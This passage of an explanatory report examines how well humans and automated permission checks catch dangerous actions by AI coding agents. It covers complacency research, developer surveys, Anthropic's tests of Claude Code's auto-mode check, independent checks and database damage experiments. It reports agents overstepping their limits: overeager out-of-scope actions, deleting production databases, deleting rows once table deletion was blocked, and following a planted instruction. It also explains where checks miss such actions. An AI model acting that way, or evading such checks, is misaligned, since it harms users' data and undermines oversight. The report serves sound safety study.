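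The figures above are invented, but the cockpit experiment contains a real case in which more failures went unnoticed with the more reliable machine. The better of the two constant-reliability systems failed twice in each ten-minute block, and about 1.3 of those failures went unnoticed. That figure is an estimate, because the 33% detection rate behind it is an average over both constant subgroups. The varying system failed 4.5 times per block on average, but people detected 82% of its failures, so only about 0.8 went unnoticed. The technical report also found that the person and the machine together did better when reliability varied. No one could have predicted this result from the machines' error rates alone.

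The formula also gives every error equal weight. If reviewers mostly catch obvious, minor errors, the loss from undetected errors could fall by an even smaller percentage than their number does.

### When failures are very rare

The gauges in those experiments failed every few minutes, whereas a good agent might go for weeks without a serious mistake. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) tested a rarer failure by having the automation fail only once. About half of the participants who had several tasks noticed it. De Waard and colleagues (1999) used a driving simulator in which an automated car failed to react to another vehicle merging dangerously in front, and half of the drivers did not retake control. Such experiments get only one result from each person, so the percentages are rough, but they are more realistic than tests with frequent failures.

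Researchers have also studied people who search without any automation for rare things, such as weapons in luggage or tumours in scans. Radiology researchers first raised the concern that rarity makes such things easier to miss, and Wolfe and colleagues tested it in a visual search experiment in 2005. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, their participants missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when 1% of the images did. Looking for one dangerous command among hundreds of harmless ones is a similar task.

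People might miss rare targets because they see them less clearly or because they have become more reluctant to report one. Signal detection theory separates the two. Let *H* be the share of targets that a person reports and *F* the share of harmless images that they wrongly report as targets. With *z* as the function that converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve,

sensitivity = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

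threshold = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]/2

Suppose a person misses 7% of targets and raises a false alarm on 7% of harmless images. Their sensitivity is about 2.95 and their threshold is 0. If the threshold rises to 0.95 and the sensitivity stays the same, they miss 30% of targets and raise a false alarm on about 0.8% of harmless images. They can tell targets from harmless images as well as before, but they need stronger evidence before reporting a target.

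*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's threshold for reporting one was about 1.8 standard deviations higher, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. The shift was not reliably smaller for professionals, such as radiologists and airport screeners, than for novices. The true effect is probably somewhat smaller than 1.8, because the smaller studies tended to report larger effects.

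Feedback after every decision made people even more reluctant to report a target. Caruso and colleagues think this is because nearly all of the feedback confirms there was nothing to find. A developer who approves hundreds of commands and sees each one run without trouble may be learning much the same thing. Inattention also contributes. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and concluded that mind wandering was the main reason people missed the rare ones.

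When items are extremely rare, people can miss far more than 30% of them. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players screen luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. They had also had less practice at recognising the rarest items, which may explain part of the gap. Reviewers likewise get less practice at recognising unusual kinds of agent error.

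Adding reviewers does not always reduce misses. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), pooling several people's judgements reduced misses in most conditions but failed in one where only 10% of the items were targets. Each person in that condition already missed more than half of the targets, so the majority usually missed them too. A rule that lets any single reviewer stop an action would avoid this problem but cause more false alarms.

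*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as particularly stubborn. One of the more promising ways to reduce it is to give people short bursts of work with frequent targets and feedback. Wolfe and colleagues found that this made people more willing to report a target, and that they stayed more willing in later work where targets were rare.

### When the machine gives advice

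An agent that asks for approval usually also explains why its plan is good. The person then has to resist a recommendation as well as notice a fault. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

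| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong. The researchers chose the suggestions, so the figures show how people respond to supposed AI advice but are little help in estimating how often a real product would mislead them.

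*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, in which correct AI advice made an accurate decision about ten times more likely, while wrong advice made people less accurate than they were with no advice. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* reports a randomised trial in which physicians followed a modern language model even when it was wrong. AI advice can still be a net benefit if it is right often enough, but some of its errors occur in cases that the person would have got right alone.

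Explanations can make errors harder to catch. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants judged whether an AI's answers were correct. Those who received an explanation written by a language model relied on the answers more and detected fewer errors than those who had only the source document. A different tool, which supplied supporting information without recommending a decision, made people rely on the AI less. To avoid a similar problem, Anthropic's engineers hide the agent's explanations from the automatic check in Claude Code, but human reviewers normally see them.

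Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments on different degrees of automation. More automation generally improved performance and reduced workload while the system worked, but it made people worse at coping when the system failed. This harm was most likely once the automation moved from analysing information to choosing what to do. Coding agents go further, since they also carry out the actions they choose.

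The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work or if they had a favourable attitude towards AI. A person can approve an agent's change with one key press, but rejecting it may mean spending an hour working out what the change should have been.

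People may also fail to notice when a system gets worse. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (Holland and Neyedli, 2025), 80 participants judged whether images were mostly orange or mostly blue after an automated assistant recommended an answer. Over 300 trials, the assistant's accuracy either rose from 50% to 100% or fell from 100% to 50%. Participants learned the right answer after every trial, yet their average trust did not follow the changes in the assistant's accuracy. Those who began with the accurate assistant trusted it more throughout, and their own accuracy fell more sharply as the assistant got worse.

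The images were almost evenly divided between the two colours, so participants may have had little choice but to follow the assistant. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, people revised their beliefs about an AI in the right direction, but too slowly. A developer whose agent gets worse after an update will probably react eventually, but perhaps only after the agent has done some damage.

Dietvorst and colleagues found that people abandon an algorithm after seeing it err. This is consistent with complacency, because a complacent reviewer misses the errors that would reduce their trust. The same developer could therefore overlook an agent's mistakes for months and then ban it after the first one they notice.

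### Objections to the idea of complacency

Some researchers doubt that complacency is as common as this evidence suggests, or that it is a useful idea at all. In 1989, Thackray and Touchstone gave people a simulated air traffic control task, with or without an automated aid that warned of conflicts between aircraft. The aid failed once early and once late in each session, but people who had it detected the conflicts about as well as those who did not. This is probably because they had nothing else to do. Participants in Parasuraman and colleagues' second experiment were also very good at catching failures when they had no other task. So the null result limits the claim without refuting it. Someone who is only reviewing an agent's work may do it well for a while, but a developer who approves an agent's commands while writing something else may not.

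In 2004, the safety researchers Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel made a more basic criticism, arguing that complacency is a folk concept, a familiar word that seems to explain an accident but only renames it. For example, an investigator may conclude that a pilot missed a warning because of complacency, when the only evidence of complacency is that the pilot missed the warning. This is a fair objection to many accident reports. Merritt and colleagues agree that defining complacency by the resulting error is somewhat circular. They favour measuring how much attention a person gives to the automation, which researchers can do with an eye tracker before anything goes wrong. The cockpit experiments' finding that the group with the steady system caught fewer failures doesn't depend on the word either.

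Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that infrequent checking can be rational. Nobody can watch everything, so it makes sense to look less often at a system that rarely fails. Even someone who divides their attention optimally will miss some failures, so a missed failure doesn't prove complacency. A person is complacent only if they check less often than is optimal.

In the earlier example, suppose that a review costs $20 of a developer's time and that a careful reviewer catches 80% of errors. If an uncaught error costs $500, reviewing one of the old agent's changes saves an average of 0.10 × 0.80 × $500, or $40. Reviewing one of the new agent's changes saves only $8, so a sensible developer stops. If an uncaught error costs $20,000, reviewing the new agent's change saves $320 and is still well worth the time. It is therefore rational to respond to a better agent by checking fewer of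 the actions where an error would cost little, while still checking those where it would cost a lot. The cockpit experiments can't show whether people do this, because every gauge fault mattered equally.

The results suggest that people often check less than they ideally should. Participants with the varying system caught far more failures than the other group and did no worse at tracking or fuel management, so watching the gauges more closely apparently didn't hurt their other work. The other group's missed failures are partly excusable, because the researchers had told everyone to concentrate on those two manual tasks.

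### Losing the skill to step in

Attention is only part of the problem, since a person can look straight at a mistake and not recognise it. In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation leaves people with two jobs, monitoring the system and taking over when it fails, and makes them worse at both. People are bad at watching a system on which little happens, and the skills they need to take over fade without use. According to *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026), her central irony is that more automation makes skilled human judgement more necessary. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

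Short periods of automation don't seem to make people worse at doing a task by hand. In another experiment from their 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues automated one of three tasks for ten minutes at a time, then handed it back. They found no lasting decline in how well people did it manually. But ten-minute periods are a poor model of a developer's daily use of an agent over a year.

In a study published in 2025, Budzyń and colleagues examined four Polish colonoscopy centres where doctors had begun using AI to help find polyps. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients during the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% during the three months after. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain some of the fall.

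Skill loss makes people miss more errors, and trying harder may not fix this. An engineer who has not restored a database by hand for two years might read the agent's recovery plan carefully and still not see that it restores the wrong copy. Skill loss also changes the human error baseline. In HEART, the method for estimating human error, unfamiliarity with a task can make a mistake up to 17 times more likely. If an engineer hands every migration to an agent, the agent could end up making fewer mistakes than the engineer because the engineer has got worse.

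## How developers approve agents' actions, and how well they catch dangerous ones

The laboratory experiments on complacency suggest that many developers who approve an agent's commands will miss dangerous ones, but they cannot show how many. Usage records, surveys and a few experiments with agents give more direct evidence.

### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses records from Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026, before auto mode existed. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved every action automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, that share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users, where a turn is one continuous stretch of the agent's work.

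Anthropic concludes from the two trends together that experienced users have stopped approving each step and instead watch the work and step in when it goes wrong. On this reading, the rise in automatic approval doesn't necessarily mean that users have become complacent.

The interruption rate would rise somewhat even if nobody became a better supervisor, because experienced users choose automatic approval more often. People who approve each action can stop the agent by refusing one, so they have little need to interrupt. If the only change were that automatic approval rose from 20% to 40% of sessions, an increase in the overall rate from 5% to 9% would require people to interrupt in 1% of turns under manual approval and 21% under automatic approval (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 21 = 5, and 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 21 = 9). A gap that wide seems unlikely, so experienced users probably also interrupt more within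 the same kind of session. They may also be giving the agent harder tasks, which Anthropic accepts as a possible explanation.

Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 of the interruptions. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had all the help they needed, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their requirements. Anthropic's list of common reasons does not include stopping a dangerous action.

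This is real supervision, but mostly of the direction and quality of the work, and it offers little protection against a single destructive command. The agent at PocketOS deleted the production database in nine seconds, and a person following along would have had to recognise and stop the command within that time. Both readings can therefore be true of the same developer, who steers the agent more actively than before but examines its individual commands less.

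### What developers say they check

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. They asked separately about reviewing the agent's code and approving its actions, because some actions leave no trace in the code. For example, a developer could read every line of a change without learning that the agent had also opened a file of passwords.

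Developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code were not much more careful about approving its actions. Of the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other 97. A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

The 61% figure overstates how general the carelessness is, because it includes anyone who said they often approved even one of the seven types of action without a close look. The share of developers who said this about any single type ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet and outside services.

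More worryingly, developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve actions with less scrutiny, and they did not make up for it with more safeguards. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Wu and colleagues still found this difference after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported less scrutiny than others for six of the seven types of action.

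In the survey, developers who inspected diffs, which show what a change adds and removes, were less likely to approve without scrutiny four types of action, including destructive commands and changes to production settings. The survey cannot show whether reading diffs made them more careful or whether they read diffs because they were already careful. It also relied on volunteers' self-reports, and the researchers kept only 203 of 583 submissions, excluding most of the others because they were completed implausibly fast.

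Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. They could choose more than one answer:

- 48% said they read permission requests carefully.
- 34% said they skim them.
- 21% said they approve by default.
- 34% said they had become less careful over time.

The last answer describes approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to permission prompts as the prompts accumulate. One interviewee complained that using an agent is pointless if "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Others paid less attention when the agent was in a sandbox, which is reasonable to the extent that the sandbox limits the damage from a bad approval.

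About 77% of respondents also said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% said the same of requests they did not expect. If people really do this, skimming harmless prompts adds little risk, because they will slow down when a dangerous one appears. An experiment can test whether they slow down.

### The test with 1,053 testers

Approval rates alone don't show how well developers catch dangerous actions. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in August it reported 97%. If only one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them, so high rates don't prove rubber-stamping. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, but they may dislike a plan for many reasons, so this is also weak evidence about whether they notice danger.

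Measuring a miss rate requires knowing which prompts are dangerous. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers through a research company to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran. Anthropic compared the testers' answers with the automatic check's decisions on the same commands.

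| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 (11.0%) | 1,053 |

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. The check's rate did not change with session length. So the testers did not slow down when it mattered, although practitioners in the survey said that they do.

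Together, the testers and the check would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, or 89.6%, slightly more than the check alone. If their errors had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the check allowed, and the combined figure would have been 90.5%. They caught only 6, so the commands that the check missed were also harder for people to catch. But this overlap lowered the combined figure by less than one percentage point, and the testers would have added little even without it because they caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

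With so many testers, chance could move the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. Any serious doubt about the figure would concern how well the test represents ordinary work.

### How far the result carries

Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result when it announced that auto mode would become the default. Its article doesn't list the commands or report how many harmless ones the testers and the check refused in the same sessions. The number of harmless commands refused matters because a reviewer who refused everything would catch 100% of the dangerous ones.

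The testers were also working in unfamiliar codebases and had nothing to lose. A developer might react faster to a command that would delete their own customers' records. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful, and many real developers approve commands at the end of a long day. The true figure could therefore be higher or lower, though it would have to be several times higher to approach the check's 89%.

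Anthropic also studied real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session for how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode.

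This evidence is useful because the harm was real, but nobody assigned the sessions to the two modes at random. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes production changes by hand. Developers who follow that advice put their most dangerous work in the manual group, which would raise that group's rate of harm even if manual approval worked well.

The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so the comparison could reverse if the safety systems flag auto mode sessions more often than manual ones. If, hypothetically, they flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious harm would appear in 6.3 of every 10,000 manual sessions (0.01 × 0.063) and 7.2 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions (0.03 × 0.024). The result would be much stronger if Anthropic published the real flagging rates.

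### How often the automatic check is wrong

The planted commands were clearly dangerous, which makes them a fairly easy test for a check. Actions that would be fine if the user had asked for them are harder to judge. In March, Anthropic tried the check on 52 real overeager actions from its employees' sessions, and it let through 17%. With only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%, so this figure does not conflict with the 11% from the later test. The employees' miss rate on such actions is unknown, because Anthropic chose cases that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards.

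In most of the misses the engineers examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission for the action.

The miss rate is also partly a result of Anthropic's choice to interrupt people less often. The check has a fast first stage and a slower second stage that reconsiders whatever the first one flags. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of the overeager actions and blocked 8.5% of ordinary harmless ones. Adding the second stage raised the misses to 17% but cut needless blocks to 0.4%.

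Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested the checks in three products independently of their makers. Each operations task, such as cancelling jobs or deleting old files, came with a fixed list of things the agent was permitted to change. Claude Code's check approved 13 of 24 actions outside the permitted scope (54%), Qwen Code's approved 28 of 35 (80%) and Codex's approved 78 of 84 (93%). The checks also blocked between 10% and 37% of permitted actions, and none blocked forbidden actions reliably more often than permitted ones.

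These rates are far worse than Anthropic's, mainly because the requests were vague. Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying that it should delete only the user's own. When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating the permitted scope, Claude Code's check approved 8% of the same forbidden actions, Qwen Code's 20% and Codex's 20–26%. The checks also needlessly blocked fewer actions. Stronger models did not reliably help when the requests were vague.

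It is somewhat unfair to blame a check for not enforcing a rule that nobody had stated. But the experiment shows that a person can have an advantage over the check, because users usually know what they meant by their own request. Anthropic's testers had much less of this advantage, because neither the code nor the project was theirs.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, wrote synthetic attacks for Anthropic and shared some of them. Claude Code's check missed 12% of the full set at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. The table lists the check's results.

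| What the check had to stop | Cases | Share let through |
|---|---|---|
| Planted dangerous commands (Anthropic, August) | 1,053 | 11% |
| Real overeager actions (Anthropic, March) | 52 | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data (Anthropic, March) | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Actions outside the scope of a vague request (Yang and colleagues) | 24 | 54% |
| The same actions, with the scope stated (Yang and colleagues) | 24 | 8% |

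The check has no single miss rate that developers could compare with their own. The results come from different versions, and the last two rows are based on very few actions. Results also varied within the same version. When Yang and colleagues resubmitted the same 24 actions twice with the original requests, the check approved 10 in one run and 16 in the other.

In the other attack test, Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, tried 720 attacks using planted instructions, and none succeeded against the latest Claude models in auto mode. But the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time when the checks were off, so the models themselves provided nearly all the resistance. The programmer Simon Willison would like independent confirmation of the claims about planted instructions. He accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that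 11% of the dangerous commands in the main test would still have run.

### The typical reviewer or the careful one

The first premise of the reviewer argument is that the check lets through fewer dangerous actions "than I do when I answer permission prompts". There is good evidence for this for clearly dangerous commands and a typical user. The testers approved 910 dangerous commands and the check allowed 116, so an agent in auto mode would have to attempt nearly eight times as many for the check to let through more than the testers did. People give agents more work in auto mode, but probably not eight times as much.

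The 13.6% figure may overstate how well the typical user catches dangerous actions, because it applies only when the user sees the prompt. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and 62% had at some time turned off the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

A company choosing a default for thousands of developers should therefore use the typical reviewer as its baseline. A team deciding who approves a particular database migration should use the person who would review it. That person may be the engineer who designed the database, with only three commands to read. Against a reviewer who misses 20% of dangerous commands, the check's advantage shrinks from nearly eightfold to less than twofold. If the reviewer wrote the request and it is vague, the reviewer may well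 do better than the check.

Anthropic made a similar distinction when it introduced auto mode. After the test with 1,053 people, it still advised reviewing high-stakes production changes by hand.

No study has measured how many dangerous commands a careful developer misses on their own production system. The nearest evidence concerns faulty code. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers do six small Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests did not detect. The instructions had warned that code could pass the tests and still be wrong.

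The programmers found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. Success rose with skill, from 17% among beginners to 57% among advanced programmers, though these groups had only six and seven people. Those who fixed the defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, while those who missed it spent 5.8. This difference suggests that quick reviews miss more, though some of the extra time may have gone into the repair.

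A subtle bug is harder to spot than a command that deletes a database, so these rates don't carry over to permission prompts. The programmers' confidence is more relevant. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Developers who believe the 13.6% doesn't apply to them because they review carefully may be right, but their confidence is little evidence of it.

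Programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks that came straight after one in which the agent's code had visibly failed. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The second group is tiny, but the result suggests that seeing an agent's code fail makes developers better reviewers only for a short time.

A team can use both the person and the check. If a careful reviewer caught half of the 116 planted commands that the check allowed, the two together would stop 94.5% of all planted commands. The reviewer would have to stay careful, which is much easier with a few prompts than with hundreds.

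### When more prompts make oversight worse

It seems safer to ask a person about more actions, since every prompt is another chance to catch a mistake. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, uses a simple model to show how this can fail. A guard gives each action a risk score and sends those above a threshold to a person, who becomes less reliable as the prompts accumulate. After *n* prompts, the chance that the person catches a dangerous action is

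reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

Here *C* is the person's capacity, the number of prompts they can review without becoming less reliable. If *C* is 25, the person catches every dangerous action up to the 25th prompt, 60% of them at the 45th, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

Suppose an agent takes 125 actions, of which 10 are dangerous, and the dangerous ones are spread evenly through the prompts. If the guard sends the person only the 40 riskiest actions, including 9 of the dangerous ones, the person's average reliability is 94%, and they catch about 8.5 dangerous actions. If the guard sends all 125, their average reliability falls to 48%, and they catch fewer than 5. The extra 85 prompts include only one more dangerous action, but reviewing them makes the person less reliable at catching the other nine.

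Turan ran the model on 125 actions that he had labelled himself, most of them deliberately hard to judge.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Missed if the guard sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan says that this is a simulation. He assumed the fatigue curve instead of fitting it to data from real people, and the conclusion follows from that assumption. In the model, fresh reviewers also make no mistakes, and tired ones never recover by taking a break.

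Anthropic's test provides rough figures for a more realistic curve. Suppose the person catches 17% of dangerous actions during the first 50 prompts and 5% after that. They would catch about 1.5 of the 10 dangerous actions with 40 prompts, and about 1 with 125. Fewer prompts are still better, but the person misses most of the dangerous actions either way. Cutting the number of prompts can help a careful reviewer stay attentive, but it does little if the reviewer was never really reading them.

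### Setting the rules in advance

A person could avoid repeated approval prompts by deciding beforehand what the agent may do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Of the assistant's 18 attempted actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and 7 were overeager, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

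One group approved or refused each action. A second group had an automatic review that allowed some actions and passed the rest to the person. The third group wrote four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| Who decided | People | Prompts per person | Overeager actions blocked |
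|---|---|---|---|
| The person, every time | 34 | 18 | 60% |
| Automatic review, then the person | 44 | 10 | 54% |
| The person's own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 40% |

The group with rules let the most overeager actions through because 114 of its 140 rules were "ask", which left the decision to a person at a prompt. Of the 148 overeager actions that ran in this group, people approved 133 when prompted, and "allow" rules let through the other 15. None of the assigned tasks required private information, so a "never" rule for it would not have interfered with them. Yet 23 of the 35 people chose "ask" for it, although they could not have known what would come up that day.

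In the second group, the automatic review referred all seven overeager actions to the person, so stopping them depended on human judgment. People approved them 46% of the time.

Some of these approvals may have been sensible. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which Yan counts as overeager because the task didn't mention it. The pattern remains when the airport call is excluded, with people approving 32% of the overeager actions they saw in the first group, 40% in the second and 61% in the third. The reason is unclear. The third group answered prompts only about the categories they had marked "ask", and 19 of its 35 members joined after random assignment had ended, though the result was similar without them.

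People who were asked to approve each action blocked 60% of the overeager ones, far more than the 13.6% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers caught. But their job was easier. They saw only 18 prompts, more than a third of which concerned overeager actions, the descriptions were in plain language, and they had no other task. The two experiments used different actions, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the testers' low rate was due in good part to the conditions they worked under. Developers who get few, clearly worded prompts could probably do much better.

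They would also need a way to measure it. Yan's participants reported a high degree of control in all three groups, including the group that let the most overeager actions through.

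## Setting access by what an error would cost

If a dangerous action can get past both the person and the automatic check, the next concern is how much damage it would do. A team has a lot of control over this because it chooses which credentials the agent holds and where the backups are. It can also estimate the damage without knowing exactly how reliable the agent is.

### Deciding by class of action

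A developer who asks "do I trust this agent?" has to give one answer for everything from fixing a typo to deleting customer accounts. It is more useful to sort actions into classes and ask four questions about each:

- How large is the worst loss that one action could cause?
- Can someone undo it, and at what cost?
- How long would it take someone to notice?
- Who would bear the loss?

How quickly someone notices a mistake matters because many ways of undoing it work only for a limited time. It also matters who bears the loss, because the developer who saves time by delegating is often not the person whose data disappears.

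| | Editing files under version control | Changing a test database | Deleting production data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst loss | Work since the last saved version | The time needed to rebuild it | Possibly the whole business |
| Undoing it | Restore the earlier version | Rebuild it from a script | Restore a separate backup, without the changes made since |
| Time to notice | Minutes to days, at the next test or review | Hours, at the next test | Minutes for a missing table, perhaps months for a few missing records |
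| Who bears the loss | The developer | The team | Customers, who had no say in it |
| Reasonable access | Permanent | Permanent, with credentials that do not work in production | None by default, and temporary access for an approved task |

These answers hold only if the set-up is what the developer thinks it is. Lemkin's agent at SaaStr was working on what looked like a development database but was also the live one. Version control has gaps too. Zhong and colleagues point out that Git, the most common version control system, does not track files outside the project or files it has been told to ignore, and keeps its history in a folder the agent can delete. Keeping a copy of the history on another server protects against that deletion. Releasing the edited code to customers is a separate action, and the worst loss it could cause is much larger than the worst loss from the edit itself.

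Tomašev and colleagues recommend a similar division. They would let an agent have standing permissions for routine work that is easy to reverse. For high-stakes work, they would grant access only when a task needs it and withdraw it when the task ends, with human approval where appropriate. If an attacker tricks the agent, the agent then has fewer valid credentials to misuse.

Developers don't seem to agree on such a division. Wu and colleagues asked the developers in their survey how independently their agents worked on 11 activities, such as testing, documentation and security. Differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation in the ratings, and differences between activities only about 2%. Some of the rest may come from developers who vary autonomy by activity, each in their own way. A company that lets each developer decide will probably end up with very different limits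 on the same work.

### How recovery changes the dollar example

In the earlier dollar example, the agent lost more than the person because 1% of its errors cost $200,000. Suppose now that the team keeps backups the agent cannot reach, and can use them to repair 95% of those errors for $2,000 each. The average cost of a $200,000 error falls to

0.95 × $2,000 + 0.05 × $200,000 = $11,900

and the average cost of all the agent's errors falls to

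0.99 × $200 + 0.01 × $11,900 = $317

The agent still errs once in 500 actions, so it loses $317/500, or about $0.63 per action, compared with the person's $2. Its average error is more expensive than the person's $200 error, but the gap is now small enough that the agent's lower error rate makes its loss per action smaller.

| Share of $200,000 errors repaired for $2,000 | Mean cost of those errors | Mean cost of all errors | Agent's loss per action |
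|---|---|---|---|
| None | $200,000 | $2,198 | $4.40 |
| 60% | $81,200 | $1,010 | $2.02 |
| 95% | $11,900 | $317 | $0.63 |

The team would need to repair about 61% of these errors for the agent to match the person. In the file incidents that Zhong and colleagues collected, 60% of the cases with a known outcome ended in full recovery, a rate that would put the agent almost level with the person. Those cases are not a fair sample of all errors, and most of the users had probably not prepared for them. They are still a good reason not to assume that 95% would be repaired without testing the backups.

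Recovery also reduces the risk of ruin. At 1,000 actions a month, a company that could not survive a $200,000 loss would have about a 21% chance of suffering one each year without backups, and about a 1.2% chance with them. Some companies would reasonably find even 1.2% too high.

### An experiment on what decides the damage

In November 2026, Kaya and colleagues reported an experiment on how much the damage to a database depends on the AI model, the permissions and the database software. They first ran 22 typical mistakes by script, without AI, on four databases. Without any preparation, each database permanently lost protected records in at least 15 of the 22 cases. With the minimum backup its maker recommends, none of them lost any permanently. The researchers made each backup just before the mistakes, with no real work in between, so the result confirms that the recommended procedures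 work but doesn't show how often companies recover everything.

They then had small AI models carry out tasks on nine databases, most of which contained a hazard. In one task, the agent was told that the disk was 95% full and that it should free up space immediately. With the default account, which is usually an administrator's, the share of trials in which protected records were permanently lost ranged from zero on Cassandra to about 15% on MySQL and SQLite. The choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of database, with the share ranging from 3% to 17% across models.

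The agents destroyed protected records in 62 of 432 trials on Cassandra. The researchers recovered the records every time because Cassandra saves a copy of a table before anyone empties or deletes it.

The percentages are weak evidence about commercial agents, because the models were small enough to run on a laptop and failed most of the ordinary tasks on three of the databases. The databases' responses are more likely to be the same with commercial agents, since a database refuses a forbidden command or saves a copy regardless of which model sent the command.

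### Technical limits and where they fail

**Least privilege** means giving an account only the permissions its work requires. Kaya and colleagues repeated the trials with restricted accounts, mostly based on each maker's guidance. The table shows how many trials permanently lost original records, excluding those that lost only a backup copy.

| Database | Default account | Restricted account |
|---|---|---|
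| Valkey | 48 of 432 | 0 of 432 |
| Kafka | 14 of 432 | 0 of 432 |
| MySQL | 31 of 432 | 29 of 432 |
| PostgreSQL | 21 of 432 | 21 of 432 |

On Valkey and Kafka, the restricted account could not run the commands that had caused nearly all of the losses. On MySQL and PostgreSQL, it could not delete a whole table but could still delete the rows inside it. When the agent tried to free up space by deleting or emptying a table and was blocked, it sometimes deleted rows instead. Many of the other losses came from an instruction the researchers had planted in a customer support note. A restricted account therefore helps only if it blocks the harmful operation, but many programs need to delete rows as part of their normal work.

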